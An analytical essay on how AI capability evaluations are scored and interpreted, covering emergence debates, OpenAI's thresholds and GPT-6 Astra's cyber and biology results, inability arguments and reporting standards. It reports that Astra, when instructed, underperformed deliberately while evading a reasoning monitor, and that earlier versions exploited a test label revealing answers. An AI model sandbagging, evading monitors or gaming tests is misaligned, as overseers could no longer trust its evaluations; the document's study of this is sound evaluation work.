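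Researchers then disagreed about which smooth measure to use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can give the correct option more probability without getting better at distinguishing it from the incorrect ones. It makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can distinguish correct options from incorrect ones. Smooth improvement in a score may therefore not mean that a model is getting better at identifying the correct answer.

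The same paper relates abilities to pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), it found that performance on some tasks rose sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous measures, so it proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This proposal hasn't settled the disagreement either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in an emergent ability after the data changed.

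All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the jumps on tasks with long exact answers, but later work suggests it doesn't explain all of them. The model size at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and Hu and Frank showed experimentally that an easier test format can make an ability appear in smaller models.

### Four kinds of disagreement

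Some of these disagreements were about facts. Mathematicians had already proved which River Crossing puzzles have solutions, and anyone could count the tokens in an answer or find the first illegal move. Such evidence settled several points. Lawsen corrected a mistaken assumption about how much the models had to write, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the impossible puzzles. Yet both said their main conclusions had not changed, which suggests they also disagreed about something other than the facts.

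Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same outputs because they score them differently. If a model solving the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, makes 40 correct moves and then an illegal one, an evaluator could give it zero or credit it with 16% of the solution. The right score depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so running more tests won't settle the choice. Someone who needs a working program or a valid list of moves can't use a partial one, so for them a jump in exact matches is a real change. A developer who wants to predict what the next model will do needs a measure that registers progress before the first exact match.

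Other disagreements were about test conditions, such as whether a model may use tools, whether it is given the strategy, and how many moves it must produce at once. More testing can show how a model performs under each set of conditions. Results that seemed to conflict may turn out to be compatible once people state the conditions, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. But testing can't show that Apple's team should have allowed tools, because they wanted to know what the models do without them.

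The remaining disagreement is about what words like "can", "reason" and "emergent" mean. Further tests won't settle whether "can reason" includes carrying out 255 steps without a mistake, or whether an ability is still emergent if a finer measure shows it growing steadily. Researchers can make more progress by making their claims more specific. Both sides of the Apple dispute could accept that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can usually write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, but that without tools it rarely lists every move correctly for eight disks. Both sides of the dispute over emergence could accept that on some tasks small models almost never gave the exact answer, although the probability they assigned to it rose with model size.

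Restating a claim works less well when a decision depends on the disputed word itself, as it may with artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that the claim holds if AGI means good performance on tasks, but not if it means a balanced profile of human mental abilities or efficient learning of new skills. A definition based on replacing workers would require evidence that the claim doesn't supply. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and applied them alone, so other people might reach different verdicts.

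If a contract or a law refers to AGI, the parties have to agree on a definition, preferably before they see the results. Aguilera Briones also recommends that they record who wrote the definition, who profits from it and who may change it. A company that gains from the verdict may still propose a sound definition, but it is not an independent judge of whether its own model meets that definition.

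## What must a report show before a safety decision can rest on it?

Some AI developers also settle definitions before they see the results, because their safety rules depend on those definitions. A developer lists abilities, such as helping beginners make biological weapons, that would make a model too dangerous to use without special safeguards. Each ability on the list is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds at two levels, High and Critical.

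Developers state thresholds in words, but tests produce scores, so somebody has to judge whether the scores meet the threshold. The developer may conclude that the model has reached the threshold, that it hasn't, or that nobody can yet rule out that it has. To show that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs examples of the model doing what the threshold describes. Showing that it hasn't takes good evidence that the model can't do those things, which is much harder to get. Concluding that nobody can rule it out takes the least evidence, because the developer only has to admit that it can no longer defend the claim that the model is below the threshold.

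The third verdict matters because unclear evidence favours release under a rule that restricts a model only after somebody proves it dangerous, but favours caution under a rule that restricts the model until the developer shows that it lacks the dangerous ability. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the model has the ability. They are then worth buying if the chance that it does is above 1%. A developer could therefore reasonably act as if a model had crossed a threshold while thinking that it probably hadn't.

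### Astra's cyber level in August and September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

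OpenAI based this verdict on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It published no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how close Astra was to either condition. But the verdict immediately led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and to begin monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

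Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any model, because another prompt or tool might reveal more. The phrase is informative only if the developer explains how much doubt is too much. OpenAI had placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical, so it presumably had some standard that Sol met and Astra did not, but the August announcement doesn't state it.

OpenAI's wording then became firmer. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet it.

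Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the least convincing part of the evidence. The benchmark uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and Astra may have read about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw, used that, and still received credit.

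OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol did, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate tests run by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when a well-defended browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. Irregular, an outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model discovered a flaw in a widely used database system, including its latest version, and wrote an attack that ran its own code on the server.

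Interpreting these results takes fewer assumptions than interpreting a benchmark score. Astra can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published, and it is very unlikely to have produced a working attack on a browser by luck. Deciding whether the results meet the first condition still takes some judgement, because the condition requires "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI doesn't define how many systems are enough. A sceptic could accept every result and still argue that a browser, an operating system and a database fall short of "many". That objection would make little difference to the safety decision, because the doubt that OpenAI expressed in August had already justified most of the same precautions.

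OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the verdict. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches Critical, and allows release once those safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The release therefore also depended on a claim about the safeguards, which needs separate evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. The attacker would still face filters and monitoring, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the release was safe.

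### Two biological thresholds for the same model

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the High threshold but not Critical. A model at High can give beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A model at Critical can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people.

OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for beginners is a lack of practical laboratory skill, so its four tests for High cover laboratory problems. In three of them, the threshold is roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach. The fourth covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work, and its threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

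| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold, but the tacit-knowledge result depends on how it treats refusals. Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. The test has 60 questions, so Astra must have answered 38 correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and the same method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to know the answers to ten of the 16 questions.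 That seems likely given how well it did on the rest, unless it refused mostly the hard ones.

High scores on these questions don't prove that Astra would help a beginner in a laboratory. The 2025 biology trial showed the same for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges this and describes the High rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies might reverse, so the verdict is closer to "cannot be ruled out" than to "reached". But the summary at the start of the same chapter says that Astra reaches High without mentioning this uncertainty. Someone who reads only the summary would think that OpenAI had stronger evidence than it claims in the detailed account.

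OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the Critical threshold, and each test has its own scale. The table gives the score of a version of Astra trained not to refuse wherever that version did better than the ordinary one.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect the human protein SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
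| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammalian receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and the DNA of its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This conclusion is weaker than it may appear, partly because OpenAI says the last three thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The first threshold is also preliminary, and if OpenAI had set it at 0.50 instead of 0.60, both Astra and Sol would have met it. The tests also concern biological design, but OpenAI lists other obstacles to making a new threat, including the need for creative ideas. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested to produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing, which suggests some progress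 in design.

One test that OpenAI retired shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, and only one did. Astra scored 0%, although the older Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would score about 20%, so ignorance of biology alone does not easily explain a zero. Some earlier versions of the model had also found a label in the test's software that revealed the number of correct answers. A reader who saw only the 0% might have found it very reassuring, and OpenAI was right to stop relying on the test.

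### The argument from inability

When a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, the reasoning usually has this form:

1. To cause the harm, somebody would need a model with ability X.
2. A model with ability X would succeed at certain proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous one.
3. The model failed the proxy tasks, although the testers made an adequate effort to get its best performance.
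4. The model therefore lacks ability X, and the risk that it will contribute to this harm is low.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind this argument. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

The first premise covers only the harms, and the ways of causing them, that somebody has thought of. If the danger is misuse, the testers need to find every route an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible, though difficult when the attacker is a government. They think the premise may be much harder to justify if the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model may find routes that no person has considered.

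The second premise requires the proxy task to be necessary for the harm. If a model could cause the harm without being able to do the task, failing it doesn't show that the model is safe. Failing a hard test is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might fail a test that is harder than the attack. To rule out an ability, the evaluator needs an easy test that every dangerous model would pass. Hard tests are better for showing that a model has the ability.

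OpenAI's protein test gives the model about half of the measurements and asks it to predict the rest. OpenAI reasons that this is a more limited problem than designing something new, so a poor result suggests that the model would also be poor at design. But a model that predicts badly might still save an expert with a laboratory a good deal of work, because she can make and test many candidates and doesn't need every prediction to be accurate. The experts who suggested a threshold of 0.60 would have to explain why a model below that level couldn't help in this way.

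The third premise depends on elicitation, and a cybersecurity example shows how wrong it can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

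Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least that a model can do but not the most. OpenAI agrees that its scores are a lower bound, and that more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A model that scores below a threshold could therefore have an ability above it. To reach its verdict on biology from these scores, OpenAI has to assume that its testers came reasonably close to the model's best performance.

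That assumption is weaker if a model can hide what it knows. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably would not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. The experiment does not show that Astra does this without instructions, but it does mean that the absence of suspicious reasoning is no longer strong evidence that the model did its best.

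Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident that she has considered the important threats, 90% confident that the proxy tasks are necessary for carrying them out, and 90% confident in her elicitation. If these are independent, she can be about 77% confident that her argument holds (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). The other 23% is the chance that the model's failure on the tests is less reassuring than she thinks. It is not the probability of a disaster, because the model may lack the ability even if the argument is faulty.

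Redwood Research argued that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test can still be evidence of safety when the danger is misuse, because testers only need to be better than the likely attackers at eliciting the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle but think current tests fall short.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an industry body, describes three kinds of assessment that can support a finding of low risk. A bottleneck assessment is the argument from inability, applied to a skill that experts think is an obstacle to causing the harm. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, and it works only if the older model really was safe and the new one isn't better at some narrow, dangerous skill. In a threat simulation, people carry out a large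 part of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model, as in the biology trial. This doesn't require experts to have identified the right bottleneck, but it takes much longer, and newer models may appear before it ends.

### Do company reports explain their conclusions?

In 2025, outside critics complained that developers' published results mostly did not support their conclusions. The scores were often high, and the companies did not explain why such scores indicated safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests in the report, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have put the model over that threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

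Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and it repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is the wrong comparison for a relative assessment, because a model can be less capable than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

The critics also suspected weak elicitation. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, but had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Both figures may be correct, but a reader deciding whether the model is dangerous needs to know which one to compare with the threshold.

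One defence of the companies is that a high score should count for little because the tests leave out long projects that need lasting memory. A model might beat experts on short questions and still be of little use to an attacker. This may be true, and it would justify a high threshold. But a developer that relies on this argument should state it in its report, so that readers can ask whether newer models still have that weakness.

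OpenAI's report on Astra is better because, for each biology test, it gives a threshold, explains where the threshold came from and shows how refusals affect the score. It also includes results from a version of the model trained not to refuse, and explains why OpenAI is retiring some tests. A reader can therefore disagree with a particular step, such as the choice of 0.60 as a threshold, instead of having to accept or reject the whole verdict.

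OpenAI still calls its thresholds "indicative" and gives no rule for combining them, so it is unclear whether two passes out of four would also have led to a High rating. The two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity contain no numbers. This matters less when a model succeeds as clearly as Astra did than it will if OpenAI wants to argue that a later model falls below the threshold.

### What reporting standards ask for

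Most proposals for better reporting focus on the details of the test, with good reason. *Evaluation Cards* collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit about half the time.

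The project traces each score back to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to a smaller version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The project's full framework also covers what ability a test is meant to measure and whether the test is valid. But because its records come mostly from what others have published, the project can show that an explanation is missing but can't supply one.

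Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues, is a 27-question form for documenting a test. The questions cover who made the test and why, where the data came from, who or what judges the answers, and what might make the results unreliable. The purpose matters because a test that developers made to guide training may be a poor basis for a decision about release. A completed form doesn't explain what a particular model's score implies.

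In Jo and Wilson's proposed Evaluation Card, the evaluator first states what a higher score should mean. She then states whether the tasks require separate skills, which sources of variation she averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory of ability. These answers connect the score to an ability, but they don't show how that ability relates to a danger. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to show this by relating their results to specific threats and giving clear reasoning for their conclusions about risk. It doesn't prescribe a form for doing so, so each company can decide how clear its reasoning needs to be.

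Official guidance is uneven. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points to the voluntary Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The Playbook distinguishes whether a system measures the right thing from whether the result holds in other settings, and it recommends that organisations document their assumptions. The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty to address what data are supposed to measure, but this duty applies to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and not to a general model's dangerous abilities.

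The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, as one of four risks that developers must assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties, such as persuasion and the ability to replicate without help. It assessed whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study got a high rating on the last point. The paper calls loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

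Their verdict on a model's awareness of its own situation ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly they scored the studies. They also warn that for the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test may be too risky to run. A regulator might therefore never get realistic proof, whether they require proof of danger before acting or proof of safety before approving a model. Requiring developers to assess a risk doesn't settle which of these standards is right.

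Mukundan and colleagues suggest a document called a Validity Case. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people, such as whether an applicant will be a good employee, but it would suit capability claims too. In it, an organisation states the exact claim it relies on, gives the evidence and explains where the claim stops applying. The organisation also specifies what will happen if the evidence proves inadequate, such as narrowing the use or withdrawing the claim. None of the forms for documenting tests includes that last step.

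Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter rule for the most dangerous systems. Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, outside experts would review them, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate. Because they believe nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, applying the rule strictly could stop the development of advanced models. People who think the risk is small will object that the rule decides the question by where it places the burden of proof. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if development didn't stop automatically, because reviewers could see which ones the conclusion depends on.

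### One claim rewritten

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI gave it 41 known flaws in V8, which is only one part of a browser. For each flaw, Astra received the source code, a short description, the official fix and the usual tools for finding faults, but no example of an attack. The result doesn't support the claim that Astra can hack any web browser.

The score also doesn't show how often Astra succeeded. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full marks for that flaw. A model that succeeded in 56% of its attempts at every flaw would have about an even chance of scoring 100%. Astra's true rate may be much higher.

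A more accurate version would be:

GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in the V8 JavaScript engine in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, succeeding at least once in five attempts at each. It had the access that OpenAI reserves for advanced security work, and the tasks supplied the source code and the fix. Software checked each success, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the result. But the tasks use known flaws, and Astra may have remembered published attacks. The test did not include a complete browser.

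This version states the system, the conditions, the success rate and the kind of task, and it includes a rival explanation that has not been ruled out. A safety official who reads it would know to ask for the success rate per attempt and for results on newer flaws. OpenAI's test with 20 recent flaws provides some evidence on newer flaws. If she wants to know whether Astra can break into a whole browser, she should rely on the experts' test instead, and ask how many browsers they tried and how often Astra succeeded.
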